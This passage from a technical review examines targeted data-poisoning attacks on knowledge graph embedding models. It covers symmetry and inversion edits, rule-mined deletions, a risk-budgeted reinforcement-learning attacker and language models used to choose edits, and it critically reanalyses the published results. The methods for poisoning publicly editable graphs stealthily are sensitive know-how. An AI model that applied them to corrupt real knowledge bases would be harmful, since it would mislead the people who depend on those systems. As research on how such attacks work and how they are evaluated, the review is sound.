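|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | if $(x, r, y)$, then $(y, r, x)$ | $(o', r, s)$ |
| Inversion | if $(x, r_i, y)$, then $(y, r, x)$ | $(o', r_i, s)$ |
| Composition | if $(x, r_1, y)$ and $(y, r_2, z)$, then $(x, r, z)$ | $(s, r_1, o'')$ and $(o'', r_2, o')$ |

Inversion links two relations such as "owns" and "is owned by". *Learning Representations for Reasoning* (2024) illustrates composition with the example that a father's brother is an uncle. The "if" part of a rule is called its body, and the "then" part is called its head. The attacker picks a rule with the decoy as its head and adds the body to the graph. The rule doesn't have to be true, as long as the model behaves as if it were.

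The patterns also leave the attacker fewer candidate edits to search. The attacker already knows the decoy's relation and one of its entities, so symmetry only requires choosing the other entity. In FB15k-237, that means about 14,500 candidates, compared with about 3.4 million for an unrestricted addition. For inversion, the attacker must also find a suitable relation, and composition requires two relations and an entity to connect them. On WN18, choosing the symmetry edits for all targets took 20 to 35 seconds, while the direct attack of Zhang and colleagues took 82 to 667 seconds.

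### Finding the right relations

Relation names don't tell the attacker which relations the model treats as inverses, so Bhardwaj and colleagues work this out from the vectors. The reasoning is simplest for additive models. If $(x, r, y)$ and $(y, r_i, x)$ are both true, TransE should have learned

$$e_x + e_r \approx e_y \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_y + e_{r_i} \approx e_x$$

Adding the two equations cancels the entities and leaves $e_r + e_{r_i} \approx 0$. The inverse of $r$ is therefore the relation whose vector is closest to $-e_r$. Applying $r_1$ and then $r_2$ adds their vectors, so $r$ is their composition if $e_{r_1} + e_{r_2} \approx e_r$.

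For multiplicative models, Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that a true triple satisfies $e_x \circ e_r \approx e_y$, where $\circ$ again multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The same steps then give

$$e_r \circ e_{r_i} \approx \mathbf{1} \qquad\text{and}\qquad e_{r_1} \circ e_{r_2} \approx e_r$$

with $\mathbf{1}$ for a vector of ones. For composition, the attacker computes the sum or product for every pair of relations (56,169 pairs in FB15k-237 and 121 in WN18RR) and picks the pair whose result lies closest to the target relation's vector.

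In the toy graph, $r$ is (1, 1), so $r \circ r$ is (1, 1) and $r$ counts as its own inverse, as a symmetric relation should. The relation $q$ is (2, 1), so its inverse would be (0.5, 1).

This last result is wrong for DistMult, which ignores the order of subject and object and can therefore represent an inverse pair by giving both relations the same vector. With a copy of $q$ as the inverse, the reversed triple (Ben, $q$, Ana) scores 6, just like (Ana, $q$, Ben), compared with only 3 when the inverse is (0.5, 1). The algebra assumes that $e_x \circ e_r$ equals $e_y$, but training DistMult only makes their dot product large. The rule suits ComplEx better. ComplEx can represent an inverse by the conjugate of the relation vector, and the product of a complex number and its conjugate is 1 whenever the number has absolute value 1.

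An attack that used the printed formula could also miss a perfect inverse. It would select the relation that minimises $|e_{r_i}e_r^\top - 1|$, where the product appears to be a dot product. If the embeddings had 200 coordinates and each pair of coordinates multiplied to 1, the dot product would be 200, not 1.

None of these conditions involves a particular entity. Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* that models therefore apply a pattern everywhere after training on a single instance of it. Suppose TransE fits one chain exactly, so that $e_x + e_{r_1} = e_y$, $e_y + e_{r_2} = e_z$ and $e_x + e_r = e_z$. Then $e_{r_1} + e_{r_2} = e_r$, and the model will infer $r$ from every other chain of $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the graph. In the examples that Kim and Kim plotted for PairRE, a distance-based model with two vectors per relation, the corresponding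 condition held about as well for rare patterns as for common ones.

An attacker could in principle teach a model a false rule with three triples, but no model fits every triple exactly in practice, and three additions can hardly outweigh the hundreds of others that determine a typical relation vector in FB15k-237. Kim and Kim did not test any attacks. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead leave the model's patterns as they are and give it new facts to apply them to.

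### Three ways to choose a decoy

The first way to choose the decoy entity looks for a case that breaks the rule. Bhardwaj and colleagues convert each triple's score into a truth value between 0 and 1, $\phi(s,r,o) = \sigma(f(s,r,o))$, and combine these values with fuzzy logic. "And" becomes multiplication, "not $a$" becomes $1-\phi(a)$, and "$a$ or $b$" becomes $\phi(a)+\phi(b)-\phi(a)\phi(b)$. The rule "if body, then head" is the same as "not body, or head", which works out to

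$$\phi(\text{body} \Rightarrow \text{head}) = 1 - \phi(\text{body})\,\big(1 - \phi(\text{head})\big)$$

This soft truth score approaches 0 when the model scores the body as plausible and the head as implausible. For symmetry, the body is $(o', r, s)$ and the head is the decoy $(s, r, o')$. The attacker picks the entity with the lowest soft truth score, assuming that the model ranks the target highly because of the pattern and that the pattern can most improve the rank of a decoy that currently violates it.

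DistMult can't violate symmetry, because the body and head always have the same truth value $p$. The soft truth score is then $1 - p(1-p)$, which has a minimum of 0.75 at $p = 0.5$. For this model, the method picks the entity whose score is closest to zero, where the prediction is least certain.

A simpler way is to choose the entity ranked just below the target, because a small change should be enough to move it above. The third way is to choose the entity whose vector has the largest cosine distance from that of the entity it replaces. This entity is unlikely to have much in common with the target's neighbours, so a fact about it should shift the vector of the target's remaining entity in a direction that hurts the prediction of the target.

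For (Ana, $r$, Ben), each method picks a different decoy:

| Candidate | Score of (Ana, $r$, candidate) | Soft truth score | Cosine similarity to Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cara | 3 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Eve | 2 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Dan | 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The soft truth score selects Dan, the ranking selects Cara and cosine distance selects Eve.

Composition also needs an entity $o''$ in the middle of the chain. This makes it harder to choose a decoy with the soft truth method, because the score now depends on two unknown entities. Bhardwaj and colleagues group the possible middle entities into 50 to 300 clusters, find the lowest-scoring decoy for each cluster, and keep the one with the lowest score overall. However they choose the decoy, they then pick the middle entity that gives the rule the highest soft truth score, reasoning that it satisfies the pattern best.

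The formula doesn't support that reasoning. The decoy is fixed by this point, so $\phi(\text{head})$ is the same for every middle entity, and the only way to raise the soft truth score is to lower $\phi(\text{body})$. If the decoy has a truth value of 0.3, a chain with a truth value of 0.9 gives a soft truth score of 0.37, while a chain with a truth value of 0.1 gives 0.93. In logic, an if-then statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, so the method chooses the least plausible chain. Such a chain might still move the vectors a lot, since training adjusts them most for facts the model scores as implausible, but it isn't the chain from which the model would most readily infer the decoy.

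### Thousands of targets

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the attacks on DistMult, ComplEx, ConvE and TransE. For each model, they targeted every test triple that the clean model ranked in the top ten, which gave 1,195 to 1,369 targets on WN18RR and 3,342 to 5,359 on FB15k-237. Each target had one decoy for its object and one for its subject, so the symmetry and inversion attacks added up to two triples per target and the composition attacks up to four. Against DistMult on WN18RR, the symmetry attacks could add up to 2,630 triples, or 3% of the training graph. The researchers also extended the earlier attacks to the subject and object sides of each target and compared them with random additions beside it.

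The table shows the targets' MRR on WN18RR. For inversion and composition, it gives the lowest MRR that any of the three decoy methods achieved:

| Additions on WN18RR | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Random, beside the target | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| Direct attack | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| CRIAGE | 0.87 | – | 0.90 | – |
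| Symmetry, soft truth | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Symmetry, next-ranked | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Symmetry, cosine distance | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Inversion, best | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
| Composition, best | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.53 |

Attacks that exploit symmetry reduce the MRR of DistMult and ComplEx by 37% and that of ConvE by 34%. (The paper reports 33% for ComplEx, which doesn't match its own MRRs.) Random additions reduce MRR by between 2% and 6%. The attack on DistMult comes fairly close to the most that one decoy per side could do. The clean model ranked 85% of the answers first. If every decoy overtook its target and nothing else changed, Hits@1 would fall to zero and MRR to about 0.46. With cosine distance, the attack lowered Hits@1 to 32% and MRR to 0.57.

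On FB15k-237 the attack is weaker:

| Additions on FB15k-237 | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Random, beside the target | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Direct attack | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| CRIAGE | 0.54 | – | 0.56 | – |
| Symmetry, soft truth | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.62 |
| Symmetry, next-ranked | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
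| Symmetry, cosine distance | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Inversion, best | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Composition, best | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

DistMult's MRR falls by 25%, from 0.61 to 0.46, but random additions alone cause nearly half of this drop. For the other three models, the best symmetry attack lowers the MRR by 0.03 to 0.07 more than random additions do. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute these results to the density of the graph, as they do for deletions, and expect a successful attack to need more additions per target.

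They also report that their attacks beat the earlier ones in all cases, but at two decimal places, two of the eight cases are ties with the direct attack: ComplEx on FB15k-237 (0.51) and TransE on WN18RR (0.24).

### Why a reversed triple is so effective

Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute the success of symmetry attacks on the multiplicative models to the models' scoring functions, which they say give a triple and its reverse equal or similar scores. This is exactly right for DistMult, but ComplEx was designed to tell the two directions apart, and ConvE treats the subject and object differently.

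For ComplEx, the explanation probably lies in the graph. Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns*, used a rule-mining program to look for patterns in both benchmarks. They found that three of WN18RR's eleven relations are symmetric and that these three cover a large number of triples. ComplEx can learn that such a relation is symmetric and treat a reversed triple as strong evidence, so an attacker who adds the reverse of the decoy triple gives the decoy the same kind of evidence that often supports the target. On the original WN18, where inverse relations provide other evidence, the best symmetry attack lowered ComplEx's MRR only from 0.99 to 0.89.

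ConvE's weakness may come from its training, which uses the same relation vector to predict both objects and subjects. Adding (Cara, $r$, Ana) therefore trains ConvE to predict Cara from Ana and $r$. If the model uses the same convolution for both tasks, it does the same calculation to answer (Ana, $r$, ?). A version of ConvE with separate relation vectors for the two directions might resist the attack better, but the study didn't include one.

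TransE can represent a symmetric relation only by giving it a vector close to zero, yet attacks based on symmetry lower its MRR too. Bhardwaj and colleagues attribute this to TransE's use of translation. The target triple $(s, r, o)$ requires $e_s + e_r \approx e_o$, but training on the added triple $(o', r, s)$ pulls $e_s$ towards $e_{o'} + e_r$. If $o'$ is far away, this moves $e_s$ away from the position that satisfies the target equation.

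The decoy need not benefit much from this. If TransE fits the added triple perfectly, then $e_{o'} = e_s - e_r$, and the decoy misses by

$$\lVert e_s + e_r - e_{o'} \rVert = 2\,\lVert e_r \rVert$$

The decoy scores well only if the relation vector is short. For longer relation vectors, the attack works mainly by displacing the subject, which many other false facts about $s$ could also do. The WN18RR results fit this account. Random additions lower TransE's MRR from 0.36 to 0.28, and the direct attack, which doesn't use patterns, does as much damage as the best symmetry attack.

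### When the graph has no inverse relations

Inversion does little on either benchmark. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest that this is because FB15k-237 and WN18RR have no inverse relations left, so the attacker has nothing to find. The later counts by Jin and colleagues confirm this for one graph but not the other. The table gives the number of relations that follow each pattern under their main settings:

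| Pattern | WN18RR (11 relations) | FB15k-237 (237 relations) |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | 3 | 26 |
| Inverse | 0 | 11 |
| Composed of two relations | 0 | 62 |

No inverse relations were found in WN18RR, even with the loosest settings. In FB15k-237, the number ranged from 4 to 67, depending on how reliable a rule had to be. Cleaning FB15k-237 therefore left some inverse relations behind, although most targets probably involve other relations.

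To test their explanation, Bhardwaj and colleagues repeated the attacks on the original WN18, which still has its inverse relations. Inversion was now the most effective attack against ComplEx, lowering the MRR from 0.99 to 0.84 and Hits@1 from 99% to 68%. Random additions left the MRR unchanged.

The other three models don't follow the same pattern. The table shows their MRR on WN18, again with the best decoy method for each pattern:

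| Additions on WN18 | DistMult | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean model) | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Random, beside the target | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Inversion | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.51 |
| Symmetry | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.41 |

Inversion attacks are hardly better than chance against DistMult and ConvE, and worse than chance against TransE, even though TransE can represent inverse relations.

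The inversion attack probably does poorly on DistMult because it searches for relations with reciprocal vectors, whereas DistMult should learn nearly the same vector for "hypernym" and its inverse, "hyponym". Adding $(o', \text{hypernym}, s)$ would then raise the score of $(s, \text{hyponym}, o')$ about as much as adding $(o', \text{hyponym}, s)$ does, and inversion would match the symmetry attack. The large gap between 0.79 and 0.50 suggests that the attack mostly picked the wrong relation, so DistMult may be quite vulnerable to inversion when the right one is used.

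### An attack that improved the model

Of the three patterns, only composition made a model better at predicting the attack's targets with every method of choosing the decoy. On WN18RR, TransE's MRR rose from 0.36 to 0.53 with decoys chosen by soft truth or cosine distance, and to 0.57 with next-ranked decoys.

Bhardwaj and colleagues argue that TransE depends heavily on composition, that WN18RR contains no composed relations, and that adding some therefore improved the model's predictions in general. As support, they show that the decoys also moved up in the ranking. The claim about WN18RR is nearly correct. Jin and colleagues found no reliable two-step rules in it. Kim and Kim, who counted every combination of relations with at least one example, found 35, of which 17 occur exactly once, compared with 5,873 combinations in FB15k-237.

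The symmetry results make this explanation doubtful. With decoys chosen by soft truth, the symmetry attack also raised TransE's MRR on WN18RR to 0.57, although it uses no composition. It raised the MRR on WN18 too, from 0.65 to 0.74, whereas composition with soft truth lowered it to 0.53. Bhardwaj and colleagues discuss only the improvement from composition.

Another possible explanation is that, for symmetric relations, the clean TransE model ranked the subject itself first. The model ranked the right answer in the top ten for all these targets, but first for only 3%, so another entity nearly always ranked higher. If $e_r$ is close to zero, $e_s + e_r$ lies closer to $e_s$ than to any other entity's embedding, and the benchmarks do not exclude the subject as an answer to its own query. Anything that lengthens the relation vector would remove this competitor and could move the right answer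 from second place to first.

Decoys chosen by soft truth could have this effect. The method looks for an entity $o'$ for which TransE scores $(o', r, s)$ as plausible and $(s, r, o')$ as implausible, which requires a relation vector some way from zero. Training on such triples would reinforce that vector's direction. Hits@1 rose from 3% to 36% with this attack, and to between 27% and 32% with composition. But the study doesn't report which entities ranked first, and this explanation accounts less well for why composition helped with all three kinds of decoy.

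### Does a successful attack reveal what a model has learned?

Bhardwaj and colleagues also present their attacks as a way to study KGE models. They argue that if a model is sensitive to a pattern, an attack based on that pattern should be effective, so the success of symmetry indicates that all four models are sensitive to it. Bhardwaj's (2022) doctoral thesis on these attacks also presents them partly as an aid to understanding the models' black-box behaviour.

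A successful attack does not show that a model is sensitive to the pattern the attack used. Even if sensitivity always led to success, the attack could have succeeded for another reason. For example, adding a reversed triple can hurt TransE by displacing the subject, with no help from symmetry. A failed attack is also weak evidence that a model is insensitive, because the attacker may have chosen the edits badly. DistMult probably seemed to resist inversion because the attack chose the wrong relation, and the way the attack chose its middle entities put composition at a disadvantage.

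The choice of decoy can also matter as much as the pattern. Symmetry attacks against TransE on WN18RR led to an MRR of 0.57 with decoys chosen by soft truth, but 0.24 with decoys chosen by another method. From the soft-truth result alone, one would conclude that TransE benefits from reversed triples.

A model that can represent a pattern in theory isn't always more accurate on it. According to *Learning Representations for Reasoning*, DistMult can model symmetry but neither inversion nor composition, TransE can model inversion and composition, and ComplEx can model symmetry and inversion. *Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024), a survey, also describes ComplEx-type models as limited when two relations combine. Jin and colleagues tested whether such differences affect accuracy by measuring the MRR of seven models separately on the test triples of each pattern. On the symmetric relations of FB15k-237,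 TransE reached 0.282, ahead of DistMult at 0.264 and ComplEx at 0.174. Composition was the only pattern on which the models that support it in theory did clearly better than those that don't.

These figures have their own weaknesses. ComplEx did so badly on three of the four patterns that it may have been poorly trained. Jin and colleagues also assign each triple to a pattern by its relation alone, so a test triple counts as symmetric even if its reverse is missing from the training graph and the model could not have used it.

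The comparison between the two versions of WordNet is the most convincing evidence that attacks are useful for diagnosing models. Against ComplEx, symmetry attacks work best on WN18RR and inversion attacks work best on WN18. The scoring function is the same in both cases, so the difference must come from what the model learned from each graph. This fits ComplEx's design, which lets it learn each relation's direction from the data. A model's vulnerability therefore depends on its training graph and can't be predicted from its scoring function alone.

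Bhardwaj and colleagues express similar doubts, calling it "challenging to make such claims" because nobody had properly defined the patterns in the benchmark graphs. They ask for datasets that each test one ability. Ben Rim, Lawrence and colleagues approach the same problem without poisoning in *Behavioral Testing of Knowledge Graph Embedding Models for Link Prediction*. An average over a whole test set doesn't show where a model systematically fails, so they adapt a software engineering method that tests specific behaviours from the outside. One could add reversed triples to a graph that contained a known number of symmetric facts and no other pattern, and see directly whether symmetry caused the damage.

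## What can an attacker do without access to the model?

Nearly all attacks so far start from the victim model's vectors, which outsiders rarely have. But training graphs often come from publicly editable sources such as Wikidata, as *Mind The Margins* (2026) points out. A KGE model learns regularities in its training graph, so an attacker can look for them there without seeing the model.

### Reading a rule backwards

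AnyBURL is a program that searches a graph for if-then rules and gives each one a confidence, the share of its predictions that are correct. A rule that makes 100 predictions, 92 of which the graph confirms, has a confidence of 0.92. Betz, Meilicke and Stuckenschmidt (2022), in *Adversarial Explanations for Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, used these rules to attack KGE models. They kept to three short forms, because earlier work suggested that KGE models represent longer chains poorly:

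| Form of rule | Example | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One fact implies another about the same two entities | if X is a related form of Y, then Y is a related form of X | 0.92 |
| A chain of two facts implies a third | a person born in a city has the nationality of the country it lies in | 0.76 |
| A fact with a fixed entity implies another | if milk contains a nutrient, so does cheese | 0.86 |

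Betz and colleagues apply such rules in reverse, starting with a prediction and looking for the known facts that would explain it. Logicians call this abductive reasoning. For each target, they find every rule that predicts it from the training graph, take the one with the highest confidence and delete the fact it relies on. If the rule relies on a chain of two facts, they delete one at random.

Suppose AnyBURL learns two rules from the toy graph. The first, with confidence 0.9, is that $r$ is symmetric. The second, with confidence 0.6, is that anyone linked to Dan by $q$ is linked to Ben by $r$. The graph contains (Ben, $r$, Ana) and (Ana, $q$, Dan), so both rules predict the target (Ana, $r$, Ben). The attacker deletes (Ben, $r$, Ana), the same triple that cosine similarity picked out using the model's vectors. Learning the rules took 100 seconds per graph, and choosing each edit took about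 0.05 seconds.

To add a fact, the attacker takes the fact they would have deleted and replaces one of its entities with a random one, keeping an entity that also appears in the target. For example, (Ben, $r$, Ana) might become (Eve, $r$, Ana), provided Eve is not already the subject of another fact with the relation $r$. Betz and colleagues call the result a "senseless statement" about one of the target's entities.

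### An evaluation that lowered the scores by itself

Betz and colleagues ran their experiments with the code that Bhardwaj and colleagues had published for their attribution study, and found a flaw in how it measured damage. The code selected targets with the usual filter, but after the attack it used a smaller one that left out the deleted triples and all test triples outside the target set.

In the toy graph, suppose the target is (Ana, $r$, Cara) and the test set also contains (Ana, $r$, Ben). The full filter removes Ben, so Cara ranks first. If Ben's triple is not a target, the smaller filter does not remove him, and Cara drops to second although the model hasn't changed. For ComplEx on FB15k-237, switching filters lowered the targets' MRR from 1.00 to 0.76 without any retraining. The full procedure, with the attack and the retraining, lowered it to 0.62. An attacker could exploit the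 flaw by deleting a true fact that outscores the target on the same query, because the deleted answer would then count as a mistake that ranks above the target.

Betz and colleagues kept the original filter in place after deletions, and after additions they extended it to cover the added triples. They also averaged five runs, because results varied substantially from run to run, and included a baseline that retrains the model on the unchanged graph. The table shows the targets' MRR, which starts at 1. The white-box column gives the best of seven methods, chosen separately for each row:

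| Graph, edit and model | Retrained only | Random, beside the target | Best white-box | Mined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, deletion, ComplEx | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.272 | 0.278 |
| WN18RR, deletion, DistMult | 0.992 | 0.916 | 0.237 | 0.244 |
| WN18RR, deletion, ConvE | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.174 | 0.175 |
| WN18RR, addition, ComplEx | 0.983 | 0.982 | 0.887 | 0.874 |
| WN18RR, addition, DistMult | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.890 | 0.876 |
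| WN18RR, addition, ConvE | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.927 | 0.878 |
| FB15k-237, deletion, ComplEx | 0.853 | 0.873 | 0.814 | 0.817 |
| FB15k-237, deletion, DistMult | 0.865 | 0.869 | 0.817 | 0.822 |
| FB15k-237, deletion, ConvE | 0.821 | 0.818 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| FB15k-237, addition, ComplEx | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
| FB15k-237, addition, DistMult | 0.870 | 0.870 | 0.828 | 0.843 |
| FB15k-237, addition, ConvE | 0.820 | 0.788 | 0.779 | 0.799 |

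The rules do about as much damage as the best white-box method in each row, and slightly more for additions on WN18RR. An attacker who can read the graph therefore gains little from also having the model's vectors and gradients.

The corrected figures also change the findings for FB15k-237, where random deletions seemed to cut the MRR by a third in the 2021 results. Retraining alone lowers ComplEx's MRR to 0.85, which explains part of that drop, but the smaller filter explains more. Deliberate deletions still do more harm than random ones, but the gap for DistMult is now 0.05, down from 0.10 in the original study. Five runs still leave some noise, since ComplEx did slightly better after random deletions than after retraining on the full graph, which can only be luck.

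Gradient Rollback's poor results in the 2021 comparison may also need correcting, because they may reflect mistakes in the published code. Betz and colleagues left the method out because its authors had told them of these possible mistakes.

These very different methods do nearly identical damage on WN18RR, probably because they delete the same triples. Betz and colleagues found that for many targets the best explanation was the reversed fact, as with "break" and "breakable". Their target selection makes this more common, because a triple qualifies only if the model ranks both its subject and its object first, and symmetric facts tend to pass that test. The comparison omits the obvious baseline of deleting the target's reverse whenever the graph contains it, which requires no rule mining or gradients.

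On FB15k-237, a target prediction usually has several supporting facts. The prediction that Miyuki Sawashiro is Japanese follows from her birth in Tokyo, but the graph also records that she lives there and that she is a Japanese voice actor. Betz and colleagues found these alternatives by repeating the attack, each time deleting the best explanation and looking for the next.

### Additions that look plausible

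A senseless statement may damage the model, but it is also easy to spot. Banerjee, Chu and colleagues (2021), in *Stealthy Targeted Data Poisoning Attack on Knowledge Graphs*, therefore gave the attacker a budget of risk. They assume that a moderator checks new facts with the existing link prediction model, and they define the exposure risk of adding a triple $x$ as

$$\rho(x) = 1 - \varphi(x)$$

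where $\varphi(x)$ is the plausibility that the clean model gives the triple, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker tries to lower the target's score as much as possible while keeping the total risk within the budget. Deletions are ruled out, because work on other kinds of graph had found them easy to detect. This costs the attacker the most damaging kind of edit.

In the toy graph with logistic scores, (Ana, $r$, Cara) has a plausibility of 0.95 and so a risk of 0.05. (Dan, $r$, Eve) scores 0, so its plausibility and risk are both 0.5. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker could add ten facts like the first or one like the second.

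Ten plausible facts may do no more harm than one implausible fact. In the CRIAGE formula, the estimated effect of an added fact contains the factor $1-\varphi$, which is also the fact's risk. For a model like DistMult with a logistic loss, a low-risk fact therefore moves the vectors very little. The attacker can gain only by finding facts that move the vectors in an especially harmful direction for their risk.

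Banerjee and colleagues use a reinforcement-learning agent for this search. The agent, called RATA (Risk Aware Targeted Attacker), is a program that learns by trial and error which choices earn a reward. It adds one triple at a time until it runs out of budget or reaches a maximum number of steps. FB15k has about 300 billion possible triples, too many to compare at each step, so the agent first chooses a subject, then a relation to go with it, and then an object. This reduces the options to about 31,000 per triple. A separate neural network estimates the value of each of the three choices.

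The agent receives its reward only at the end. After $T$ steps, with $f$ for the target's score on the clean graph and $f_T$ for its score after the additions, the reward is

$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{T} + \varepsilon\Big)\,(f - f_T)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The second factor rewards damage. The first favours longer sequences, because spreading a fixed budget over more additions forces each one to be less risky.

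The agent can work without gradients but needs $f_T$, the score from a model trained on the altered graph. A deployed service returns scores only from its current model, so an outsider would have to train copies of it for the agent to learn from thousands of trial sequences. The attack therefore requires more than ordinary queries, even though Memariani and colleagues class it as black-box.

Banerjee and colleagues used FB15k and WN18 to compare RATA with CRIAGE and the direct attack of Zhang and colleagues. They targeted 100 of the 500 most plausible test triples and 100 of the 500 least plausible. They report state-of-the-art damage at a fraction of the risk, but neither older attack is designed to limit risk, so a comparison under a risk budget puts both at a disadvantage.

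*MaSS* (2023) also aims to add facts that make sense, without access to the model. It criticises earlier attacks for ignoring the meaning of the facts they generate. Its method adds paths of facts that steer the model towards a chosen conclusion.

### Asking a language model which fact matters

An attacker can use the names and, often, descriptions of entities in a knowledge graph, which KGE models such as DistMult ignore. *Exploiting Pre-Trained Language Models for Black-Box Attack against Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents PLM-Attack, which converts triples into vectors with a language model already trained on large amounts of text. According to Li and colleagues, PLM-Attack combines these vectors with information from random walks, paths that move from each entity to a randomly chosen neighbour, to find the most influential triple next to the target.

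In LLMAtKGE, published in October 2025, Li and colleagues have a language model choose the edit and explain its choice. A target in FB15k-237 can have too many surrounding facts to fit in the model's input, and long lists also make its reasoning unstable. In one early trial, it wrote "I'm really confused now" after going back and forth between two candidates.

LLMAtKGE therefore shortens the list first. It uses the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to convert the target and each neighbouring triple into vectors, then keeps the neighbours most similar to the target, for example the top ten on FB15k-237. Li and colleagues improve this filter by training the Llama model to classify statements made from triples as true or false. They also give it a summary of the graph up to several steps around each entity, built from the vectors of a TransE model that the attacker trains. This tuning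 took about three hours on WN18RR and eight on FB15k-237.

The attacker then gives the shortlist to a second language model, Qwen3-8B, as a multiple-choice question. In the prompt, the attacker states the aim of stopping a KGE model from predicting the target, gives a worked example, lists the candidates and can add descriptions of the entities. For the target that "feverish" is a derivationally related form of "pyrexia", Qwen3-8B selected the reversed fact for deletion, because the two directions support each other.

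For additions, the method keeps the relation and one entity of an influential triple and replaces the other entity. The candidates lie two or three steps from the target, and the filter favors entities that are central in the network by three measures. In the fever example, the language model replaced "pyrexia" with "unfitness", producing a triple that links "feverish" and "unfitness" as related forms. The explanation in its output was that the two words are close in meaning but the adjective for "unfitness" is "unfit".

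Li and colleagues compared the three black-box methods with one edit per target. After deletions, the MRRs were:

| Deletion | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, random | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| WN18RR, AnyBURL | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| WN18RR, PLM-Attack | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| WN18RR, LLMAtKGE | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237, random | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
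| FB15k-237, AnyBURL | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237, PLM-Attack | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| FB15k-237, LLMAtKGE | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 |

LLMAtKGE does the most damage to the three multiplicative models on WN18RR. Li and colleagues think this is partly because the language model had learned much of WordNet's vocabulary in training. On FB15k-237, its deletions against DistMult are hardly better than random ones (0.65 compared with 0.66), and PLM-Attack does more damage to both DistMult and ComplEx. The figures for random deletions are close to those from 2021 and far below the 0.82 to 0.87 that Betz and colleagues measured with the corrected filter. This suggests Li and colleagues used the older evaluation, which would make every attack on FB15k-237 look stronger than it is.

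Additions favour the mined rules. On WN18RR, the MRRs after one addition per target were:

| Addition on WN18RR | DistMult | ComplEx | ConvE | TransE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| AnyBURL | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| PLM-Attack | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| LLMAtKGE | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

This may be because AnyBURL's replacement entity can come from anywhere in the graph, while LLMAtKGE picks one that is close in meaning and within three steps of the target. A nearby entity makes the false fact more believable but probably moves the vectors less.

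The comparison is less reliable than it looks because the WN18RR deletion row for LLMAtKGE combines results from two versions of the prompt. The MRRs are 0.22, 0.23, 0.16 and 0.66 with entity descriptions, and 0.21, 0.21, 0.14 and 0.73 without them. The row takes its first three figures from one version and the last from the other. The differences are small for the multiplicative models, but against TransE the version without descriptions does no better than random deletion.

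Li and colleagues write that they attack only test triples that all four models rank first, but in the 2021 study TransE ranked just 15 WN18RR test triples first. If they applied this rule strictly, their WN18RR results would depend on very few triples.

The white-box results conflict. Li and colleagues report that deletions chosen by influence functions leave ConvE with an MRR of 0.86 on WN18RR, the same as random deletions, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues reported 0.22. The 0.86 is close to what Bhardwaj and colleagues found for two simpler methods, which compare the feature vectors of triples by distance or cosine and left ConvE at 0.88 and 0.87. Similarly, for additions against TransE, Li and colleagues report 0.86 for influence functions, while Bhardwaj and colleagues reported 0.77 for influence functions and 0.87 for the cosine of feature vectors. Li and colleagues may have mislabelled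 one of the similarity measures as influence functions. Until someone repeats the experiment, their table is weak evidence that LLMAtKGE beats influence functions against ConvE.

The language model's written explanations need similar caution. The worked example in the prompt already explains that removing a reversed fact weakens the prediction, so the language model doesn't have to infer this. (The reasoning in the printed example supports candidate 1, but the answer given is 3.) The example isn't essential, since the attack still lowers DistMult's MRR to 0.24 without the example or the descriptions. But the reasoning can be wrong even when the choice is good. In the fever case, the language model correctly interpreted one hypernym fact as meaning that hyperpyrexia is a kind of pyrexia, then interpreted the next one backwards and labelled it incorrect. The explanations give reasons for choosing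 an edit, but nobody has tested whether they also describe what happens inside the KGE model.

### Weakening the rules of the whole graph

*Untargeted Adversarial Attack on Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack that weakens the regularities many predictions share, without knowing the test questions. The attack learns these regularities as rules, using a neural rule learner called NCRL, and uses up to 50 of the most confident rules for each relation.

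One such rule might be that a person born in a city was also born in the country where the city lies. If the graph lists both the city and the country where Zoe Saldana was born, the fact about the country is a case in which the rule holds. Zhao and colleagues score each triple by the combined confidence of the rules that lead to it, and delete the triples with the highest scores. Betz and colleagues instead delete a fact that a rule starts from, which removes the evidence for a single prediction. Deleting the conclusions leaves that evidence in place but gives the model fewer examples from which to learn the rule.

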